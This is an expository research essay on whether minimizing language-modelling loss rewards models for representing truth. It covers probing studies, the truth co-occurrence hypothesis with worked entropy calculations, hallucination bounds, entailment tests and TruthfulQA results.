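# Whether Lowering Language-Modelling Loss on Factual Text Gives Models an Incentive to Represent Truth

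## What language models are trained to do, and what representing truth would mean

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. The writing includes both encyclopedia articles and conspiracy theories, with no labels marking which sentences are true, and the model is scored only on how well it predicts the next words. Yet researchers can often tell whether a sentence is true from the numbers inside the model as it processes that sentence. One explanation, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that separates true from false predicts text better. Another is that the model tracks something that usually accompanies truth, such as an encyclopedic style or a widely shared opinion. Choosing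 between these explanations depends on what training rewards, what the internal measurements detect, and what "truth" means.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". During pretraining, the model predicts what follows the opening of a passage, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

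The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(\text{actual next token})$$

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the model gave "Louisiana" a probability of 0.5 and "Louisiana" came next, the loss on that token is 1 bit. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.15 bits, and at 0.01 it is 6.6 bits. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats instead, so the first two values become 0.69 and 0.11. The loss on a corpus is the average over all its tokens.

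The loss is an average over what people wrote, so it is lowest for a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that after some phrase 90% of passages continue with the correct word and 10% with one particular wrong word. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 does worse, at 0.68 bits, because its loss on each wrong continuation is 6.6 bits. The loss has no term for accuracy about the world, so any pressure towards truth has to come from how true and false sentences are distributed in the text.

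### Hidden states, attention and normalization

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand of them) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In each layer, attention mixes weighted information from earlier tokens into each token's hidden state, so that the vector for "Orleans" reflects that "New" came before it. A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately.

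In models that generate text from left to right, tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so in "New Orleans", "New" receives nothing from "Orleans". The model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector at the last layer. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, everything relevant to that prediction must therefore reach that vector.

Transformers also normalize their vectors, which means rescaling them to a standard length. The simplest version divides a vector by its length, $v/\lVert v\rVert$. The vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (3, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.32), so shrinking the second number raises the normalized value of the first. The probability a model assigns to a word can therefore rise or fall because of a change elsewhere in the vector.

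### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that takes a hidden state as input and outputs a guess about some property of the text. To build one for truth, researchers collect statements with known truth values, usually half true and half false. They run each statement through the model, whose parameters stay fixed, and record the hidden state at the last word or the closing full stop, because only there can information from the whole sentence have arrived. They fit the probe on some of the statements and test it on the rest. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used four statements for fitting to every one for testing, and a probe of the form

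$$p(x) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and the sigmoid maps the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. Such a probe is linear, and $\theta$ defines a direction in the space of hidden states. If true and false statements separate along that direction, it is a truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also tried a cruder method that requires no fitting. They set $\theta$ to the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average hidden state of the false ones.

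Accuracy is the share of test statements that the probe labels correctly, so guessing scores 50% on a balanced set. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked true statement gets a higher score than a randomly picked false one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ordering, and below 0.5 when false statements tend to score higher than true ones. The two measures can differ. For example, two true statements might score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, but with a cut-off at 0.5 the accuracy is only 50%.

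Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe may compute the answer itself. If a hidden state holds both the word the model expected and the word that came, a flexible probe could compare them and classify the sentence as true or false, even if the model never makes that comparison. *Perturbation* (2026) lists this among the standing objections to probing, along with the simpler objection that probes find correlations.

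### The finding that raised the question

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a representation of truth without using truth labels, even to train the probe. They gave a model each yes-no question twice, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and looked for a direction that assigned the two versions probabilities that were far apart and added up to about one, as those of a statement and its negation should. The resulting classifier averaged 71% accuracy, four points above the models' own calibrated answers. This average somewhat overstates what pretraining alone achieves, because some of the models had been trained further on labelled tasks. GPT-J, the only ordinary left-to-right predictor among the six models, reached about 62%.

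Several groups followed within a year, most of them using labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the hidden states for all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic, with average accuracies between 71% and 83%. *Inference-Time Intervention* found truth-related signals in some of a model's attention components but none in many others. Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over between subjects as different as the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. These results were puzzling because the labels used to train the probes had played no part in pretraining the language models.

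Later work has mostly accepted the basic finding. *DePass* (2025) reports accuracies often above 90% in the middle and late layers of Llama and Qwen models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) assumes linear readability and examines how much of truth a single direction captures.

### Decodable, used, rewarded

Discussions of these results tend to conflate three claims about truth. Truth is decodable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states. The model uses it if the model's outputs depend on what the probe recovers. Training rewarded representing it if having that information lowered the loss.

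*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives an example of information that can be decoded from a source that doesn't use it. A man forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is reliably wrong. The uncle's remarks contain accurate information about the market that the nephew can decode, but the uncle still buys shares according to his own bad forecasts. Similarly, a successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model, but it doesn't show what the model itself does with that information.

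Showing that a model uses a representation of truth requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for true statements. One direction in LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.85. In *Represented but misread* (2026), however, probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements about cities and countries (an AUC of 1) in two models that had only been pretrained. One model's own true-or-false answers tracked the truth only weakly, and the other's were inversely related to it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for category membership. Probes could often read which category a thing belonged to in Qwen3 14B, but pushing along the probes'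 directions barely changed the model's word predictions.

Decoding a truth direction from a model is evidence that training rewarded it only if the model also uses it. Training changes parameters only through their effect on the loss, so a direction that no prediction depends on cannot have lowered the loss and must be a by-product of something else. Even a successful intervention does not fully show that pretraining rewarded the direction, because most such experiments have the model label statements as true or false, while pretraining rewards predicting ordinary text, where that task seldom comes up.

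For a representation to count as something like a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein say it should be accurate, used by the model, coherent, and work the same way across subjects. Coherence means that a sentence and its negation get opposite values, while a sentence and its paraphrase get the same value. Levinstein and Herrmann, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, add that the representation must be capable of being wrong.

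### Four things "truth" may stand for

In the plainest sense, a statement is true if it agrees with the world, as "New Orleans is in Louisiana" does. Most probing studies look for representations of truth in this sense.

"True" can also mean the answer most frequent in the corpus. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) train a small model and define a subject's true attribute as the one that the training data usually pair with it. When a misconception is common, the most frequent answer can be false. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the scientific facts in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset include "Humans have five senses", which is not unambiguously true.

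What a writer believes is also distinct from what is true. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. The writer's beliefs bear more directly on predicting the next word than the facts do, because the writer chooses the words.

Finally, a statement may merely sound plausible, meaning that its words often occur together. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Experiments can therefore distinguish plausibility from truth fairly easily.

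Distinguishing truth from common opinion is much harder, because experimenters need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and such statements are, almost by definition, widely believed. Marks and Tegmark say they do not try to distinguish true statements from those that are widely believed or believed by educated people. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as a problem for any probe judged by accuracy alone, since "true and easily verifiable online" would fit the usual datasets just as well as "true".

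### What an incentive is

Here, an incentive is the amount by which a piece of information can lower a model's best achievable average loss. The term doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Suppose a corpus is half British and half American, and a certain word is spelled "colour" nine times in ten in the British passages and "color" nine times in ten in the American ones. A model that ignores the variety of English can do no better than give each spelling a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that infers the variety from earlier words can give the likelier spelling a probability of 0.9, which lowers the average loss to 0.47 bits. The incentive to track the variety is therefore 0.53 bits per occurrence of the word.

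Levinstein and Herrmann reject some critics' argument that a system which only predicts words cannot be sensitive to truth. They say this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it, since an investor can care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. But they do not conclude that language models must track truth. Philosophers and biologists have described environments in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and some in which forming beliefs at all is a handicap, so whether text favours tracking truth is an empirical question.

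A model may not learn to represent truth even when doing so would lower its loss. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial sequences, 99% of them true, in which knowing whether the first statement was true helped to predict the second. The transformer memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches. Representing truth would have lowered the loss throughout training, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, so a shorter or coarser training run would have missed it.

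A truth direction can also form without any incentive. When every sequence is true, representing truth doesn't help predict the next word, so the incentive is zero. A simplified version of the network, with its attention pattern fixed in advance, still formed a truth direction in this case. When the attention was trainable too, the network soon learned to attend only to the current token, and no truth direction appeared.

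## Why tracking truth can lower prediction loss

Ravfogel and colleagues, who named the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, say that true statements cluster together, as do false ones, because some speakers are consistently more truthful than others. They calculated, for a deliberately simple case, how much this clustering can help a model predict text.

### A passage with two claims

In their model of text, a passage has four tokens, $x, y, x', y'$. The first, $x$, is a subject such as "the capital city of France", and $y$ is an attribute such as "Paris". The third, $x'$, is another subject, chosen independently of the first, and $y'$ is its attribute. Each subject $x$ has exactly one correct attribute, $g(x)$.

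One toss of a weighted coin, $T$, determines the truthfulness of the whole passage. With probability $\rho$, $T=1$ and both attributes are correct. Otherwise $T=0$, and both attributes are independent random picks from a set $A$ of possible attributes. $T$ never appears in the text, so it is a latent variable that a language model can only infer. The single toss represents the hypothesis, because with a separate toss for each claim, the first claim would carry no information about the second.

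### The loss with and without the truth variable

Suppose a language model has memorized $g$ and has to predict $y'$. If it also knows $T$, its best strategy is simple. When $T=1$ it gives $g(x')$ a probability of 1 and has no loss. When $T=0$ it can only spread its probability evenly over the $|A|$ attributes, for a loss of $\log_2|A|$ bits. The average is

$$L_T = (1-\rho)\log_2|A|$$

A model that ignores $T$ has to use one set of probabilities for both kinds of passage. The correct attribute appears whenever $T=1$, and occasionally by luck when $T=0$, so its probability is

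$$\alpha = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

Each of the $|A|-1$ wrong attributes has probability $\beta = (1-\rho)/|A|$. The best achievable loss is the entropy of this distribution, meaning its average surprise:

$$L_{\neg T} = -\alpha\log_2\alpha - (|A|-1)\,\beta\log_2\beta$$

As $A$ grows, $\alpha$ approaches $\rho$, and the wrong attributes together have a probability approaching $1-\rho$. Since $-\log_2\beta = \log_2|A| - \log_2(1-\rho)$, the second term of $L_{\neg T}$ approaches $(1-\rho)\log_2|A| - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$. Its first part is exactly $L_T$, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves

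$$L_{\neg T} - L_T \;\to\; -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho)$$

$H_2(\rho)$ is the binary entropy, the average surprise of the coin toss. When there are many attributes, a random pick is almost never the correct one, so $y'$ nearly always reveals the result of the toss. The model that ignores $T$ therefore has an average loss per passage about $H_2(\rho)$ higher than the model that uses $T$.

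| Share of truthful passages, $\rho$ | Average gain (bits) | Gain on a truthful passage | Gain on a false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

When falsehood is rare, most of the gain from tracking truth comes from the few false passages. At $\rho=0.99$ they account for about four fifths of it, because a model that always relies on what it has memorised assigns very low probability to the false statements.

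The limit is a good approximation even for a modest number of attributes. With 512 attributes and $\rho=0.8$, knowing $T$ lowers the loss from 2.52 to 1.80 bits, a gain of 0.717 compared with a limit of 0.722. With only two attributes and $\rho=0.5$, the gain is 0.31 bits compared with a limit of 1, because a randomly chosen attribute is correct half the time.

The size of the incentive depends much more on how strongly truths cluster in real text. In the model, the two claims are always both truthful or both random. Suppose instead that half of all claims are true, and that the two claims are both true or both false in 90% of passages. With many attributes, the gain from knowing whether the first claim is true is then 0.53 bits. If the two claims match in 60% of passages, the gain is 0.03 bits.

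### Checking a claim against memory

No one tells a language model the value of $T$. It has to infer $T$ from the first claim, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(T=1 \mid y=g(x)) = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/|A|}, \qquad P(T=1 \mid y\neq g(x)) = 0$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and 512 attributes, a correct first attribute raises the probability that the passage is truthful from 0.8 to 0.9995, and an incorrect one lowers it to zero. The model should therefore give $g(x')$ a probability of 0.9995 after a correct first attribute and 0.002 after an incorrect one. The loss "without $T$" is the loss of a model that doesn't compare $y$ with $g(x)$, even though its context contains both subjects and the first attribute. The model has an incentive to make this comparison because doing so lowers its loss.

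The model can make the comparison only if it has stored the relevant facts. If it hasn't learned the correct attribute of $x$, every $y$ looks equally likely in a truthful and in a false passage, so the probability of $T=1$ stays at $\rho$. It also has to know the correct attribute of $x'$; otherwise, knowing that the passage is truthful won't help it predict that attribute. A model that has memorized half of the facts can therefore use a truth check in only about a quarter of passages.

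Memorizing the facts also lowers the loss far more than tracking truth does. With 512 attributes and $\rho=0.99$, a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 9 bits on $y'$. Memorizing the facts reduces this to 0.17 bits, and adding the truth check reduces it to 0.09. This fits the order that Ravfogel and colleagues observed in training, where a linear truth signal appeared long after the model had memorized the facts.

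The check doesn't require $g(x)$ to be true, so where $g(x)$ is a popular misconception, it would flag the correct answer as a mismatch. False answers don't have to be random either. If false passages took their answers from a second fixed list, the gain would again be exactly $H_2(\rho)$, but $T$ would mark only which list was in use.

### The general form of the gain

The same reasoning applies to any feature of a context. Let $C$ be what a model already uses, $F$ a further feature, and $Z$ the token to come. The best achievable loss from $C$ alone is the conditional entropy $H(Z\mid C)$, the average surprise that remains once $C$ is known. Adding $F$ lowers it to $H(Z\mid C,F)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

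$$H(Z\mid C) - H(Z\mid C,F) = I(F;Z\mid C)$$

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of extra information, for any loss function, as the drop in the best expected loss. Under the paper's requirement, processing the predicted variable must never increase this benefit if the processing keeps everything the variable reveals about the extra information. The paper shows that when there are at least three possible outcomes, as there are with any vocabulary, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

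*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) proves the corresponding result for messages that lose information. Under logarithmic loss, the receiver's extra loss equals the information about the target that the message did not carry. A hidden state can be treated as a message that compresses the context. If it leaves out whether earlier claims were true, the extra loss is the information about the target that this fact would have added to the rest of the message.

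The incentive depends on the condition on $C$. If the model already represents the source of a passage, and the source determines how truthful the passage is, then representing truth separately does not improve its predictions, so there is no incentive to do so.

The gain also accumulates over a passage. Suppose $n$ claims share one value of $T$ and the set of attributes is large. A model that tracks truth incurs the loss from uncertainty about $T$ only at the first claim, while a model that ignores truth incurs it at every claim. Tracking truth therefore saves $(n-1)\,H_2(\rho)$ bits, or about 6.5 bits for ten claims at $\rho=0.8$. But training averages the loss over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary writing are not the deciding word of a factual claim. If one token in fifty is a deciding word, a gain of 0.72 bits on that token averages to about 0.014 bits per token.

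### Errors in generation and errors in classification

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) take a different theoretical approach in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They divide the plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that all training text is valid. They define a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which half of the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if one calls a string valid when the model assigns it a probability above $1/|E|$.

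Their main result links the model's rate of generating errors, $\text{err}$, to its error rate on this task, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof counts two kinds of misclassification: accepted errors and rejected valid text. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts many errors, the model generates many. If the classifier rejects much of the valid text, the model has put too little probability on strings above the threshold, and the missing probability must be on strings below it. Valid strings can have at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, so nearly all the rest must be on errors.

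The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often strings above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. If it were large, multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and renormalizing would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about half a percent. If the right date appears nowhere in the training data, a model cannot distinguish it from the wrong ones, and a calibrated model has to make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues also show that, for arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays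 in the corpus appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A weak model can err even where there is a pattern to learn. For example, a model that predicts from only the two preceding words cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is too far back.

The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the claim that pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination. The bound also supports a link between prediction and truth, because it implies that a well-calibrated model that seldom generates errors must have probabilities that separate valid strings from invalid ones.

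This conclusion is weaker than it may seem. The classifier uses the model's output probabilities, so the theorem does not establish whether the hidden states contain a truth feature. The only fact about $V$ used in the proof is that it contains all the training text, so "valid" could also mean "widely believed" if the corpus contained only widely believed statements. Kalai and colleagues note that real corpora contain many factual errors and that models reproduce them.

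The bound and the co-occurrence argument also concern different abilities. Checking earlier sentences to track whether the current passage is truthful lowers loss only in a corpus that mixes true and false text. With no falsehoods in the corpus, it gains nothing, since $H_2(1)=0$. Learning the facts lowers loss in any largely truthful corpus, because the model can then give false continuations a low probability.

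True text alone may also be a poor source for learning what falsehood looks like. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting false outputs from correct examples alone is as hard as language identification, which means working out which language a stream of sentences comes from. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible for many families of languages. If the detector also sees errors labelled as errors, detection eventually succeeds for every countable family. The errors in web text are unlabelled, but in the two-claim model frequency substitutes for labels, because the model can check a subject's other attributes against the most common one.

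### Traces of entailment

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) starts with why people follow one sentence with another. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. They are more likely to write something consistent and informative, such as "One is orange". Predicting the next sentence well therefore seems to require some sensitivity to what sentences imply.

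A sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ if $y$ is true in every situation in which $x$ is. In the theory, each speaker has a fixed set of beliefs $w$, which the reader cannot see, and the probability of a text is an average over speakers. Much like $T$ in the two-claim passage, $w$ affects every sentence, and earlier sentences give evidence about it.

The simplest speakers pick at random from all the sentences they believe. For them, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

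$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where $xy$ means that the speaker says $x$ and then $y$. Everyone who believes that John has at least two cats also believes that John has at least one, and so is as likely to say the second sentence next as to repeat the first. If $y$ did not follow from $x$, some speakers who believed $x$ would never say $y$, and $p(xy)$ would be lower.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also consider speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the cost of saying it. They call these speakers Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. The test for entailment becomes

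$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $\$$ marks the end of the text. Each side compares saying $y$ with stopping. The two are equal when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after $y$ itself.

The proof makes the demanding assumption that the model has learned the distribution perfectly. Estimating the test from raw sentence counts would take about $10^{10}$ sentences if each had four words, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ if each had ten. A language model can generalize to sentences it has never seen, but a low loss doesn't ensure that it estimates the test accurately. The test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability of an immediate repetition, and repetitions are so rare that a model can estimate this probability badly with almost no effect on its loss.

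Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, using sentence pairs that crowd workers had written or labelled. The scores separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, and models that predicted text better generally separated them better. But contrary to the prediction, entailed sentences were more likely than others to come next, except in a few constructions such as those with "and" and "or".

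To find out why, they searched several corpora for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. The share ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce at most about 0.001%. People repeat themselves for emphasis, as in a restaurant review that complains of a lemon in a beer and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." People also state conclusions after giving their reasons. Allowing for listeners who miss a sentence did not explain the reversal. Allowing for explanations might explain it, since a conclusion is easier to take in after its reasons.

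The 2022 theory was therefore wrong about how redundancy affects ordinary writing, but the follow-up supports its broader premise that relations of meaning affect which sentences appear together. The result is still limited as evidence about truth, because a model could perfectly represent which sentences entail which others without representing whether any one of them is true. The theory's speakers are sincere but may be mistaken, so two speakers with opposite beliefs provide equally good evidence about entailment.

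### What low loss guarantees about longer passages

All these arguments show that certain information would lower the loss. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) ask instead what a model with low loss must be able to do over several sentences. They answer this for recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a working memory.

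A distinguisher is a small network that reads some text and the next $k$ tokens and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for real ones. One theorem covers a model trained to the lowest loss possible for its size. If a slightly larger model would barely improve on that loss, then no distinguisher below a certain size has an advantage of more than a chosen $\epsilon$.

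The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a better language model. If a distinguisher has advantage $a$ over a window of $k$ tokens, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags reduces the average loss by at least $a^2/4k$ nats per token. For a ten-token window and an advantage of 0.1, that is 0.00025 nats. The improved model is only slightly larger, so if a slight increase in size reduces the loss by less than this, no such distinguisher exists.

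In the two-claim passage, a distinguisher could flag every case in which the first attribute is correct and the second is not. Such passages hardly ever occur in the corpus, but at $\rho=0.8$ a model that ignored $T$ would produce them about 16% of the time. The distinguisher would therefore distinguish the model's output from the corpus, which means the model's loss could still fall. The distinguisher would need to store the facts to flag these cases, and the model size required by the theorem grows in proportion to the size of the distinguisher. Cao and Vempala give a similar example in which the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network can check. A large enough model trained to minimize loss on this text will generate correct derivations within the window.

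The guarantee covers how well the model matches the corpus, including the corpus's errors. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size, which gradient descent may fail to do. Although the required size grows only polynomially with $k$, the bound on running time grows exponentially.

### Equal predictions, different hidden states

Even if a model matched its training text perfectly, that would not determine how it arrives at its predictions. For example, the two-claim passage could have only three attributes, and the model's last hidden state could consist of two numbers, which makes it a point in a plane. Each attribute has an output vector in that plane, and the three vectors point 120 degrees apart. The closer the hidden state lies to an attribute's direction, and the further it is from the origin, the more probability the attribute gets.

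After a correct first claim, the best hidden state lies away from the centre in the direction of $g(x')$. Across all passages, these states form the three corners of a triangle. After an incorrect first claim, the best prediction is one third for each attribute, which puts the hidden state at the centre. These hidden states give the best possible predictions, but no straight line separates the centre from the three corners, so a linear probe cannot separate the two cases. A probe that measured distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. If the hidden state had a third number that recorded whether the first claim was correct, and the output vectors gave that number zero weight, the predictions would be identical and there would be a truth direction.

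Some theorems limit this freedom. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews one about models that make exactly the same predictions. The last hidden states of such models must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation if both the hidden states and the output vectors span the whole space. The third number in the example breaks this condition. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem: under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them.

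But real models' predictions match only approximately. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can make arbitrarily close predictions while their last hidden states are far from linearly related. Their construction swaps the output vectors among the possible tokens and moves the hidden states to match. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become nearly certain of the same tokens and the difference between their predictions vanishes, but their hidden states remain just as different. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between the representations of trained image classifiers with similar accuracy. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be less severe in large models.

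These theorems concern the last layer, but many truth probes are applied to the middle layers, where a model's representations are even less constrained. With 512 subjects and 512 attributes, there are about 134 million possible contexts $x, y, x'$. A large enough network could store a separate prediction for each, without ever computing one truth value that applied to all of them. It would have the same loss as a network with one general truth check, so any reason to expect the general check must come from the network's limited size and how training proceeds.

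## Why source, style or common opinion might serve as well

How much a model gains from checking claims depends on what else it can use to predict the text. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that truth correlates with style, topic and frequency in natural text, so they built an artificial corpus without stylistic cues. Models trained on real text have such cues, and might predict just as well from them as by checking claims.

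### A visible source can make truth redundant

Suppose half of a corpus comes from an encyclopedia, where each statement is true with probability 0.95, and half from a forum, where the probability is 0.60. Within each source the statements are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Overall, 77.5% of statements are true, which leaves an uncertainty of $H_2(0.775) = 0.769$ bits about whether the next statement is true. Knowing the source lowers this to

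$$\tfrac12 H_2(0.95) + \tfrac12 H_2(0.60) = 0.629 \text{ bits}$$

A model that can't see the source can still get evidence about it by checking whether the previous statement is true. If it is true, the probability that the passage comes from the encyclopedia rises from 0.5 to 0.61, and the next statement is true with probability 0.81. If it is false, the probability of the encyclopedia drops to 0.11, and the next statement is true with probability 0.64. The average uncertainty about whether the next statement is true is 0.749 bits.

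| What the model knows | Uncertainty about the next statement (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate | 0.769 | – |
| Whether the previous statement was true | 0.749 | 0.02 |
| Whether each of the previous ten was true | 0.659 | 0.11 |
| The source | 0.629 | 0.14 |
| The source and all earlier truth values | 0.629 | 0.14 |

Once the model represents the source, checking whether earlier statements are true doesn't lower its loss any further, because the next encyclopedia statement is true with probability 0.95 whatever came before it. The truth values of neighbouring statements, $T_1$ and $T_2$, have mutual information $I(T_1;T_2) = 0.02$, but they are independent given the source $S$, so $I(T_1;T_2 \mid S) = 0$.

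True statements cluster in this corpus, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts, so measuring the clustering in a real corpus is not enough to establish an incentive to represent truth. Recognizing the source may also be easier to learn, since a heading or turn of phrase can reveal the source before the first claim, and the model needs no facts to notice these cues. It still needs facts to use them, but it doesn't have to judge whether the sentences it has already read are true.

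The example assumes that each source is equally reliable throughout, but real sources vary. Suppose that half of the forum's posts come from careful writers, who are right 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, who are right 30% of the time. The forum's average accuracy is still 60%. But even when the model has identified the source as the forum, checking whether the previous statement in a post is true reduces the loss on the next one by 0.10 bits, about five times the reduction in the original example when the source was hidden. Credibility can also change within a sentence, as when a newspaper quotes an unreliable speaker.

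Style could also screen off truth among texts from the same source, if writers who are careless with facts also wrote carelessly. This is the idea behind persona accounts, in which a model infers the kind of writer from the wording. It works only to the extent that style predicts accuracy within a source, and polished nonsense and badly spelled good advice are both common. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model formed a truth direction with no help from wording, so style is not necessary for one to form. Their result leaves open whether a model would check claims when the wording already gives most of the answer.

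### When most people are wrong

A model that checks claims against its memory will mark a popular mistake as true. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) defined an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely under the training text, and wrote 817 questions to elicit such answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, an early large language model, replied "You smash a mirror," while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

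The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Part of that decline could come from the scoring, because uninformative answers count as truthful and small models gave more of them. But larger models also did worse at choosing from a list of answers, where an uninformative reply was not possible. The choice of questions could also explain part of GPT-3's decline, since the researchers had dropped questions that its largest version consistently got right. But they did not filter questions this way for another family, GPT-Neo/J, and found a similar decline.

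Lin and colleagues tested whether the odd form of the questions was to blame by changing one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. The researchers concluded that correct answers to the original questions were "not incentivized by the standard LM objective".

The decline with size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that scores now seem to improve with size even in models that have only been pretrained, though it is unclear whether this holds for freely written answers. Further training also helps, with chat models scoring substantially higher than pretrained models of similar general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from 2024, was probably close to human performance on a version of TruthfulQA with two answer choices.

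Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared the benchmark scores of 63 pretrained models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a commonsense test rose, up to a certain model size, and beyond that size both rose together. The turning point ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. The Phi and Qwen3 families, whose training data was more carefully curated, showed no decline at any size tested. This is consistent with curation removing popular mistakes, but Amin could not separate the effect of the data from that of other changes in training. The turning points are also uncertain. The estimate for Pythia is 3.5 billion parameters, but its interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion.

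Loss fell smoothly across the eight Pythia models. It can therefore fall steadily while answers become less truthful. The later improvement in truthfulness does not show that large models predict the truth regardless of what people say. A larger model may be better at recognizing that a question about broken mirrors, asked in a quiz format, tends to come from a page that debunks superstitions. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark, which has been public since 2021.

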